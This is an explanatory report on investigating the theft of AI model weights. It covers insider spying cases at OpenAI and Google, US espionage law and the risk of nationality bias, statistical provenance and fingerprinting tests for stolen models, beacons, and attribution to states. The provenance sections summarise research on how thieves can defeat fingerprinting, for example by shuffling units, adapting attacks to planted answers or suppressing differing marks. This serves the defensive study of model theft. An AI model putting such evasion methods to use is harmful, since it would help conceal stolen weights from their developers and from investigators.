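Corvane should call the FBI before it questions anyone. In December 2015 Twitter confronted and suspended another employee, Ali Alzabarah, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. American prosecutors later accused him of spying for that country. If the FBI is involved from the start, it can have a warrant ready, seize the phone before the suspect wipes it, and perhaps watch him meet whoever is paying him.

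Waiting is also risky, since the suspect keeps his access in the meantime. Corvane could quietly limit what he can open, though he might notice. The risk is greater with weights than with documents because one copy is enough to run the model. If the drive may still be in the suspect's home, the FBI has good reason to search at once, even if it then never learns who was going to collect the drive.

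### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and most of the public information about his case comes from prosecutors' allegations.

**30 September 2026.** According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's staff found a recorder in the USB port of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies it as a thumb-sized development board made by the Chinese company Seeed Studio. Hobbyists can buy the same board, so the device doesn't point to China or any other state.

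Security cameras filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. An investigation limited to people allowed into the room would have missed him. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify the person responsible, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026).

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, nine days after the discovery, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The National dates the arrest to 8 October. Investigators found a similar device in his bag. OpenAI may have kept him at work while it gathered evidence. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) dates footage of him planting a recorder to 5 October, five days after the first discovery. KQED doesn't explain the date, which could be a mistake.

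**13 October.** The court unsealed the complaint, which accuses Alfozan of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The charge requires no connection to a foreign government, but officials presented the arrest as a national security matter. FBI Director Kash Patel said the recorder was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton spoke of "foreign threats".

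In an early statement, OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The company didn't explain which records it had checked.

On 18 and 19 October, prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family in 2025 and 2026, most recently four days before his arrest. The royal was recruiting him for a Saudi AI initiative and wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Cybernews, citing CNBC, reports that the filing doesn't state whether the royal told him to plant a recorder or steal anything.

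According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a report by Fortune, prosecutors allege that Alfozan opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and used an internal OpenAI tool to ask about meetings with a Saudi ministry and HUMAIN, the Saudi state AI company. The prosecution's material also included photos from his phone of another recorder and of television panels elsewhere in OpenAI's offices, and prosecutors thought he might have been planning to install more devices.

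Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report that, according to the same filings, Alfozan, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and child left on a flight booked by her brother-in-law, a Saudi naval officer. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his full bail. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse called this "a complete blank check" and kept him in custody, since a defendant who isn't risking his own money has less reason to stay.

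Alfozan's lawyers offered innocent explanations. They said his wife had to leave by 12 October because her work authorisation had ended, and that she had permission to return. He was about to start parental leave, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and expected to become an American citizen soon. They said the electronic devices in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. According to UA.News, the consulate had also promised not to issue him travel documents.

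Prosecutors submitted all this to show that he might flee. Close ties to Saudi Arabia support that argument whether or not anyone there had asked him to record meetings, so the filing is much weaker evidence of spying than it may appear. A prince recruiting for a national AI project could have sent the same messages as an intelligence officer cultivating a source. The queries about HUMAIN are more suspicious, but a man considering a job in Saudi AI could have made them out of self-interest.

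In November, prosecutors said that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with various people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). They had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI in September. He had allegedly used AI to transcribe these recordings, sorted them by date and uploaded some to Dropbox. The files are strong evidence that he made recordings, and the sorting suggests that he or someone else meant to use them. Dropbox's access records might show whether anyone else opened the uploads, but prosecutors don't appear to have said that anyone did.

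Alfozan denied stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. District Judge Vince Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's case, doubted that Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge. In the week before the next bail hearing, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or a foreign government's agent.

On 24 November, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, half of which Alfozan had to pay himself. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan had to wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. At the hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one device and found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This seems to contradict what prosecutors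 had said the week before. One possible explanation is that having secret material is not enough to prove theft, because prosecutors must also prove what the defendant intended to do with it.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, again citing his communications with Saudi officials. KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to seek a delay. Reuters reported in October that prosecutors might bring further charges (*Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*, 2026).

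### Linwei Ding

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. According to his indictment, he pasted the material into a notes app on his company laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files. The files covered Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, but the charges did not mention model weights.

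While copying the files, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that claimed experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google didn't discover the theft until seven months after the last of those uploads. The indictment says that in early December 2023 the company noticed him uploading other files while he was in China. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and then resigned. In late December, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the stolen files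 to his own computer, according to NDTV Profit. He kept his access for three weeks after the interview had warned him.

On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access and searched his network history, which revealed the year of uploads. Camera footage then showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, so the door records alone would have suggested he was in California. Mint reports that the employee was an intern and that prosecutors said Ding wanted to appear to be at work.

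The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. Eighteen officers and agents took part, and agents questioned him in a car for about three hours without telling him of his right to remain silent. In his *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025), Judge Chhabria barred prosecutors from using what Ding had said. He allowed the evidence from Ding's devices because Ding had given up his passwords voluntarily. Prosecutors could therefore still use the files proving the theft, but not anything Ding had told the agents about why he took them, and the question of China later depended on his intentions.

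### What prosecutors have to prove about a state

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) is taking a secret to benefit anyone other than its owner, knowing or intending that this will harm the owner. Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) is taking a secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, an organisation it controls, or its agent.

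Neither crime requires a government to have been involved. Ding tried to have the espionage charges dismissed, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, but Chhabria replied that section 1831 has no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. A thief could be guilty of economic espionage without the government he meant to benefit knowing about him. Even if Ding's espionage convictions had survived, they would not have shown that China was responsible for the theft, because a state's responsibility is decided under separate law, based on what the state did.

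| Crime | What prosecutors must prove about a foreign government | Longest prison term per count | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting oral communications (section 2511) | Nothing | 5 years | Alfozan, awaiting trial |
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Nothing | 10 years | Ding, convicted on seven counts |
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | The defendant intended or knew that it would benefit | 15 years | Ding, convicted on seven counts, then acquitted by the judge |
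| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent (section 951) | The defendant agreed to act under its direction or control | 10 years | Abouammo, convicted |

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of all 14 counts, one of economic espionage and one of trade secret theft for each of seven categories of secrets. Prosecutors relied heavily on his application in late 2023 to a government talent programme in Shanghai. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), he wrote that he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The Justice Department argued that he meant to benefit organisations under the Chinese government's control by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and chips.

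The argument's weakness was that Ding had applied to the programme months after the uploads, while the law required the intent to exist when he committed the theft. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* quotes Chhabria as saying that it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. On 20 August he threw out the seven espionage convictions. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he noted that nothing at the trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

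The judge left the trade-secret convictions in place. In June, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he had written that there was "overwhelming" evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan. He made no accompanying finding about the state.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient for a systematic theft. Ding is appealing his conviction.

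In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in his business network (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The government could impose the sanctions without proving to a jury that China's government was meant to benefit.

Chhabria's ruling leaves open whether China's government was involved. He had to decide whether a reasonable jury could find the charge proved beyond a reasonable doubt, while an intelligence agency could use secret evidence and judge state involvement merely likely. The public evidence, however, fits an ambitious founder who wanted government money at least as well as it fits a spy.

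Investigators can link an insider to a state if they catch the person recruiting him. In 2017 the FBI approached an engineer at GE Aviation whom Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, had invited to give a talk in Nanjing. The engineer cooperated and agreed to meet Xu in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in 2018. An American jury convicted him of attempted economic espionage in 2021. The case worked because the FBI found the engineer while Xu still wanted something from him. Once model weights have been stolen, the officer may have no reason to meet his source again.

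### Nationality as evidence

Investigators who suspect a particular country may miss the thief if they look only at employees who come from there. Suppose 60 people at Corvane could have taken the weights and 20 of them are citizens of country X. Assume that X is behind the theft and that each of its citizens is three times as likely as anyone else to have helped. The chance that the thief is one of the 20 is then 60%, which is 3% for each of them, compared with 1% for each of the other 40. An investigator who looked only at the 20 would miss the thief 40% of the time, and one who accused one of them at random would be wrong 97% of the time. Because the calculation assumes that X is responsible, investigators can't then use the suspect's citizenship to prove it.

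The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, shows how poorly supported suspicion can do harm. Its stated aim was to counter economic espionage and other threats from China, but many of its cases concerned academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese funding or jobs. The FBI spent nearly two years watching Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, without finding any espionage. Prosecutors charged him with hiding from NASA his work for a Beijing university. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him.

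Prosecutors also accused Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of concealing ties to China from the Department of Energy. They dropped the case in January 2022 after officials at the department indicated that its forms had not required him to disclose them.

In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* examined 148 defendants in China Initiative cases. Nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted, partly because some cases were still open. The initiative did have successes, including the conviction of Xu. When Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the programme, he said he had found no decisions based on bias. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one name had created a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

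That concern came up again in Ding's case. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, and he upheld the trade-secret convictions. Prosecutors documented the theft well, but they seem to have assumed too quickly that a founder with a Chinese company was working for the Chinese state.

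A tie to a foreign country can still be a useful lead, for example if an employee has relatives there whom the government could threaten. Investigators can look for evidence of such pressure whatever the employee's citizenship. China has also recruited Americans with no family ties to it, such as Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who received a 20-year prison sentence in 2019 for passing it secrets.

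### When outsiders use an insider's login

In the original Corvane theft, the analysts found that the hackers had used Ines's login and also broken into a foreign ministry. This doesn't clear Corvane's staff, because the hackers may have bought the login from Ines. Her flights on two of the four nights show only that somebody else was using it then.

In March 2022 Microsoft reported that a criminal group called Lapsus$ had offered to pay employees of the companies it was attacking, or of their suppliers, for passwords and for approving login requests.

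Investigators therefore have to establish how the thief got Ines's login. A password-stealing program on her laptop or a fake login page in her browser history would suggest that she was a victim. It would look worse for her if somebody had used her home internet connection, a few days before the theft, to register a second phone for approving logins. Unexplained payments to her would also look bad. Investigators can also check how the thief found the weights. An outsider usually has to search for them, so a thief who went straight to the right folder may have had help. A week before the theft, "grebe" had asked about Corvane's storage system on a private forum, which is some evidence that he had no well-informed accomplice.

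An apparent insider may also be an outsider hired under a false identity. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs under false or stolen identities, and accomplices in the United States host their company laptops so that they appear to work there. One accomplice, Christina Chapman in Arizona, helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in 2025. If Corvane had hired one of these workers, its personnel file would contain the wrong name, photo and address. Investigators might still identify the state responsible sooner than they did with Ding, because the salary payments and the laptop's location could connect the worker to a scheme that the FBI already attributes to North Korea.

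## Identifying stolen weights after they are used or released

A thief who leaves no useful trace at the developer may still expose himself by using or releasing the model. Months after the theft, Corvane might find a model suspiciously similar to its own on a download site or behind a foreign company's chat service. Investigators can then run a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model derives from another's weights. If they have the suspect model's weights, they can compare the two sets directly. If the suspect model is an online service, they can only send it questions and study the answers. They cannot test a model that a ministry runs on a closed network.

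The thief will probably have changed the weights, perhaps by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data), pruning it (deleting parts of it), or merging it with other models, for example by averaging their weights. After any of these changes the files would no longer match exactly, so a useful test has to recognise a modified copy. It must also not identify a model as stolen when it was trained independently and merely behaves in a similar way.

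### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units. The random numbers from which training starts determine their order, and swapping two of them doesn't affect the model's answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that relies on a derived model inheriting this order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If a layer had five units, two unrelated models would agree on all five positions by chance once in 120 times. With thousands of units and dozens of layers, the probability is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent.

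Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, derives from Llama 2 but had 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, the test did not identify either as a copy of the other. They also found that Miqu, the Mistral model that leaked in early 2024, derives from Llama 2.

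A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't make the model worse, so Zhu and colleagues built a sturdier version. In most current models, each of these units has two sets of weights, and anyone who moves a unit must move both. The new test matches the two models' units twice, once with the values from each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also traced each layer of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B to the layer of a larger model that Meta had pruned to make it. Unlike the original test, it has no mathematical guarantee on its error rate, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like chance, as they should.

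HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, combines weight matrices so that shuffling the weights cancels out. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), it also turns the result into an image that people can compare by eye, and uses a zero-knowledge proof, which could let a developer convince outsiders of a match without revealing its weights. However, *SELF* (2025) showed that someone who chooses HuRef's inputs carefully can make two unrelated models appear to match, so the accused would need a say in how the test is run.

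*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the internal values that two models produce at one layer when given the same 200 questions. For each model, investigators calculate how similar those values are for every pair of questions, then score how well the two sets of similarities agree, from 0 to 1. The models can differ in size. After 700 billion tokens of fine-tuning, REEF still scored a derived model at 0.996, while HuRef's score had fallen to 0.23, from 0.999 at 1.8 billion tokens. REEF also recognised models that had lost up to 90% of their parameters. Zhang and colleagues thought the computing time needed would discourage a thief from fine-tuning much further, citing 25,000 processor hours for 500 billion tokens. A state with 100 such processors would need about ten days, though a frontier model would take longer than the small one in their example.

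REEF's weakness is that it can wrongly identify one model as derived from another. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that its scoring formula can give 0.976 to two sets of random numbers when there are few questions and many internal values. Their corrected formula reduced that score to 0.001 but still did not cleanly separate related models from unrelated ones. Seven related pairs averaged 0.80 and unrelated pairs averaged 0.65, and the two ranges overlapped. One small Qwen model scored closer to a different Qwen model, which Tang and colleagues counted as unrelated, than to its own fine-tuned version. In REEF's original tests, unrelated models averaged only 0.24, but Tang and colleagues tested mostly newer models, which may have learned from more similar data. Their own method, which follows how the internal values change from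 layer to layer, separated the model families much better, but other groups have had little time to test it.

Other work from 2026 examines the weights themselves. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) found that independently trained models share part of the pattern its test detects, so the test must first subtract the shared part. The method in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) separated all 29 pairs in its comparison, as did an adapted HuRef. The paper left larger models, hostile fine-tuning and merging for further study.

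*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that combines four kinds of weight comparison and samples a model's file instead of downloading all of it. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its test and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. It can also estimate each parent's share of a merged model, because averaging weights also averages the samples. In one case, its estimates came within 0.011 of the published values. The sample takes up about 1.5 megabytes, so Corvane could give investigators one instead of two terabytes of weights.

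### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. For each layer of a model, the group measured how widely the attention weights, which control how the model relates words to one another, spread around their average. The resulting curves for the two models had a correlation of 0.927. Unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and derived models above 0.9. Bin Adil and Aamir call the group anonymous, but *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a paper on the method with six named authors.

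Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's. The analysis disappeared from the site where the group had posted it, and no neutral party repeated it, so the dispute ended without a finding.

The evidence justified a closer look but was too weak to prove the claim. The curve reduces billions of weights to one number per layer for each type of matrix, and two companies that made similar design choices might arrive at similar curves. The range for unrelated models also depends on which models the group chose to compare. The more robust test by Zhu and colleagues would have been more informative because it looks for thousands of matching units, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison of Pangu and Qwen. Even a conclusive match would have shown that Huawei misrepresented where its model came from, not that it stole weights, since Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B for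 anyone to download and modify.

### Testing a model through its answers

When the suspect model is an online service, investigators can look for knowledge that it could hardly have gained except from the stolen model. In June 2024 the developers of MiniCPM, a Chinese model that can read images, accused the makers of Llama3-V of copying it. Llama3-V could read characters on ancient bamboo strips, a skill the MiniCPM team had taught its own model using unpublished scans. Two of Llama3-V's makers apologised.

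Developers can plant such knowledge on purpose. In Instructional Fingerprinting, which Jiashu Xu and colleagues presented in 2024, the developer trains the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt. Suppose Corvane planted 20 such prompts before the theft, and tests on other companies' models show that an unrelated model gives the expected answer to any one of them 1% of the time. The suspect service gives five of the 20 expected answers. There are 15,504 ways to choose five prompts out of 20, so the probability of exactly five matches by chance is

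15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 1.33 in a million.

Adding the probability of six or more brings the total to about 1.4 in a million. Corvane could test 10,000 unrelated models and still have only a 1.4% chance of a false match. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% rate. If unrelated models gave the expected answer 5% of the time, five or more matches would happen by chance about 2,600 times in a million. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, which would be wrong if several had similar wording and one chance match made others more likely.

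A stolen model may also lose its planted answers. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), two methods that use planted answers, Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash, succeeded 52% and 58% of the time on 48 modified models, while HuRef and REEF, which need the weights, identified the parent every time. *ImF* (2025) points out that planted answers often look unnatural because they have little to do with their prompts. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), attackers who adapt to a fingerprinting method can defeat most existing methods with little loss of model quality. Keeping the details of a fingerprint secret helps. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested a method that finds identifying prompts without changing the model, and nearly all copies remained detectable when the attacker knew only the general approach.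 But Corvane has to send its prompts to the suspect's service, where the operator can record them, so it may be able to use each prompt only once.

A developer that planted no hidden marker in its model can compare ordinary answers instead. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave two models the same random prompts and counted how often they produced the same next token. They avoided prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost every model continues in the same way. They then repeated the comparison with several unrelated control models. If the suspect model agreed with Corvane's on 46% of prompts and no control did on more than 31%, the gap over enough prompts would be hard to explain as chance. In tests on more than 600 models, the method found 80 to 90% of the derived ones, and 90 to 95% of the matches it reported were correct.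 An error rate of 5 to 10% is too high for a government to rely on in accusing another. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

Similar behaviour can also have an innocent cause. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, showed that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. Their test instead uses the order in which the original model saw its training examples, which similar data can't reproduce. Models memorise later examples slightly better than earlier ones. If Corvane shuffled its data before training, an unrelated model should not favour the examples that came late in that order.

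The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for one family of models and 5 million for another. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of getting such a result by chance was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. The test still detected the training order in one model after a further 544 billion tokens of training. It also suggested that a well-known research model had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one named in its documentation. Corvane would need complete records of its training order, and would have to disclose some of them for outsiders to check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

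*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a list of a model's likely ancestors, which suits merged models because they have more than one ancestor. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 names on average. The method guarantees a limit on the chance of leaving out a true ancestor. Wrongly listing a model that is not an ancestor is the more important risk for an accusation of theft, and the paper has only experimental results on that risk, from models of up to 3 billion parameters.

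| Method | What investigators need | Changes it survived | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden units | Both models' weights | 750 billion tokens of fine-tuning; pruning; retraining of single layers | The simple version fails if a thief shuffles the units |
| HuRef | Both models' weights | 1.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning; averaging with similar models | Loses the match after heavy fine-tuning or the removal of whole units |
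| REEF | Both models' weights, and hardware to run them | 700 billion tokens of fine-tuning; 90% pruning; averaging | Unrelated models can score as high as related ones |
| Planted answers | Access to the suspect model; planting before the theft | Succeeded just over half the time on 48 modified models | A thief who adapts can defeat most versions |
| Next-token comparison | Access to both models | Found 80 to 90% of derived models | One in 20 to one in ten accusations was false |
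| Training order | Access to the suspect model; the developer's records | 544 billion tokens of further training; averaging | Needs many queries; weaker on small, badly damaged models |

All the output tests can give a false alarm if the suspect service secretly passes its customers' questions to Corvane's model, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did with Claude. The answers would then match because they came from the original. Corvane can check for this by searching its logs for the test prompts it sent to the suspect. If they reached its servers moments after it sent them, the service is reselling access and may not have the weights at all.

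### Marked copies and beacons

A developer can also mark each stored copy of its weights so that a leaked model can be traced to the copy it came from. Suppose a developer called Corvane stores its weights in Oregon, in Frankfurt and in an offline backup. It writes 40 secret prompts with planted answers, and flips a coin for each prompt at each site to decide whether that site's copy will learn the answer. A model later appears online and gives 12 of the planted answers, all of which the Frankfurt copy had learned. The chance that the Oregon copy had also learned all 12 is 1 in 4,096. Investigators would then concentrate on who could read the Frankfurt copy, although an intruder in the Oregon network might have fetched the file from Frankfurt.

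A thief with two copies could compare their answers and suppress the ones that differ. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) assigns fingerprints at random for this reason, so that any two copies share some. In Corvane's case, the Oregon and Frankfurt copies would have about ten of the 40 answers in common. Those ten would still point to both sites if the thief suppressed the rest, and the chance that the backup had all ten would be about one in 1,000. According to *BlackCATT* (2026), simply marking each copy is not enough when several holders combine theirs, and a thief may prefer an earlier version with weaker marks.

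Published tests still use models far smaller than frontier models. *ZK-Trace* (2026) put a hidden mark in each copy of a small model and identified the source of a single leaked copy every time, whether there were 10 copies or 40. The marks reduced each copy's accuracy by 4.8 to 6.1 percentage points, a loss that a developer would be unlikely to accept in its best model.

Mistral may have used a mark of this kind. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked Miqu and that the leaked copy was watermarked. He didn't say whether the watermark had identified the customer.

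A beacon is a file or credential that alerts its owner when someone uses it. It would have to accompany the weights, because common weight formats contain only numbers and labels and can't run a program. For example, Corvane could leave a password for an unused cloud account beside the weight file. Nobody would have a legitimate reason to use it, so any login would suggest a break-in, and the account's logs would record the network address, time and software used.

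Beacons are better for detecting a theft than for identifying the thief. *CLOUDBURST* (Weinberg, 2026) simulated 21 cloud beacons against attackers of varying skill, with ten possible culprits. The most confident identification reached a probability of about 52%, compared with 10% for a random guess and Weinberg's target of 85%. His measure of how useful a beacon's signal was for attribution fell from about 0.79 to about 0.2 within 48 hours, as cloud machines shut down and restarted. He states that none of the set-ups reached the 85% target but also reports how many signals it took to reach it, which seems inconsistent.

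In practice, the address could belong to another hijacked machine, like the router in São Paulo. A careful state would open the stolen files on computers with no internet connection, where a beacon can't send anything. If the files have been passed on, a buyer or a curious researcher may trigger the beacon.

### From the model to the thief

A match between weights shows that somebody had the original file. It rules out distillation as the full explanation, and Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent. A match between outputs is weaker evidence because distillation can also make two models answer alike. Planted answers to secret questions help because a company that distilled Corvane's model would be unlikely to ask those questions by chance.

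Neither kind of match shows how the current user got the weights. Suppose a company in country X runs a model that matches Corvane's on every test. The company may have hired the thief, bought the weights from a criminal, received them from its government or downloaded them from a public forum. If the weights were posted on a forum, thousands of people could have copies, and possession would prove nothing about the theft. But if the company was already offering the model to customers three weeks before the forum post, it must have got the weights another way. Corvane can also compare the stolen model with the versions it saved during training. If the closest one dates from 3 May, the thief must have copied the weights on or after that day, and investigators can ignore anyone who lost access before then.

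A state that runs the model only for its own officials avoids almost all of these tests, but investigators might still have text that officials wrote with it. Kuditipudi and colleagues could link as few as 320 tokens of text to a very small model by repeating the last part of the original model's training with the data in different orders, then checking which version best predicted the text. The test stopped working once the model was fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as the original training used. With 7-billion-parameter models, 640 tokens typically gave a result that would occur by chance about once in 700 times, though this figure varied widely.

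Even a clear match wouldn't prove theft, since an official could have written the text with an ordinary paid account. Corvane could search its customers' logs for the same passages, and finding them would explain the match. If it found nothing, the official might have used a stolen copy, edited text from an ordinary account, or used an account with a cloud company whose logs Corvane can't see.

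## Linking the thief to a government

If investigators trace the Corvane theft to grebe and his employer, a firm that sells hacking services to its country's security ministry and to private clients, they still have to find out whether the ministry was involved. State direction means that a government ordered or controlled the theft, while state awareness means only that it knew about the theft. The firm's location is not evidence of either, and its client list shows only that the ministry could have requested the theft.

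A government acts through people, so investigators look for an exchange about Corvane between an official and the firm. Most of the evidence that could reveal one comes from intelligence services.

### Evidence of what an official asked for

A message in which an official asks for the theft would settle the matter. American prosecutors claim to have something close to that in the case of Xu Zewei, whom Italian police arrested over the Microsoft Exchange intrusions. According to the indictment unsealed in July 2025, Xu told an officer of the Shanghai State Security Bureau in February 2020 that he had broken into the network of a university in Texas. Three days later the officer told him to open the mailboxes of particular researchers working on COVID-19. Xu worked for a private company, Shanghai Powerock, but if the account is right, an official chose what he took. Xu's lawyer said police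 had the wrong man.

Intelligence services can also get into the attackers' own systems. In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the Netherlands' intelligence service, the AIVD, had broken into APT29's network in 2014. Its officers could also watch the corridor outside the hackers' office through a security camera, and they compared the faces they saw with those of known Russian spies. This kind of access can show who the attackers are, where they work and what they are doing.

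American prosecutors used similar evidence in July 2018, when they charged 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with hacking the Democratic Party. On 15 June 2016, somebody had used a Moscow server run by a GRU unit to search for English phrases such as "worldwide known". A few hours later the same phrases appeared in the first blog post by "Guccifer 2.0", linking this supposed lone hacker to the GRU unit.

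Payments show that two parties do business, but investigators need other evidence to tie a payment to a particular job. Suppose the security ministry normally pays grebe's firm $400,000 a quarter, and an extra $3 million arrives nine days after the last night of copying. The ministry may have ordered the theft, or the firm may have stolen the weights on its own and then sold them to the ministry. A contract that names Corvane and is dated before the theft would rule out the second explanation.

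Human sources and defectors can report orders that nobody wrote down, but they can also lie, especially if they want money or asylum. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented the mobile biological weapons laboratories that the United States described to the UN Security Council in 2003. If a former ministry employee said her superiors had ordered the Corvane theft, investigators would want details they could check, such as the date of the extra payment.

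Governments keep most of this evidence secret because publishing it would usually destroy the source. If a ministry learned that someone was reading its messages, it would change its phones or look for a spy. The evidence may also belong to an ally. *De Volkskrant* reported that the Dutch services were angry when American officials told reporters that a Western ally had helped the United States.

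Secrecy can also make a government's public case weaker than its private one. If the United States was monitoring North Korean networks before the Sony attack, the researchers who doubted the FBI's attribution may not have seen the evidence that persuaded the government. They were still right that the public evidence did not prove the claim.

### What contractors' files show

In February 2024 someone posted several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub. The files gave outsiders a rare look at a contractor's side of its dealings with the state, and included contracts, product brochures, staff chats and records of foreign targets.

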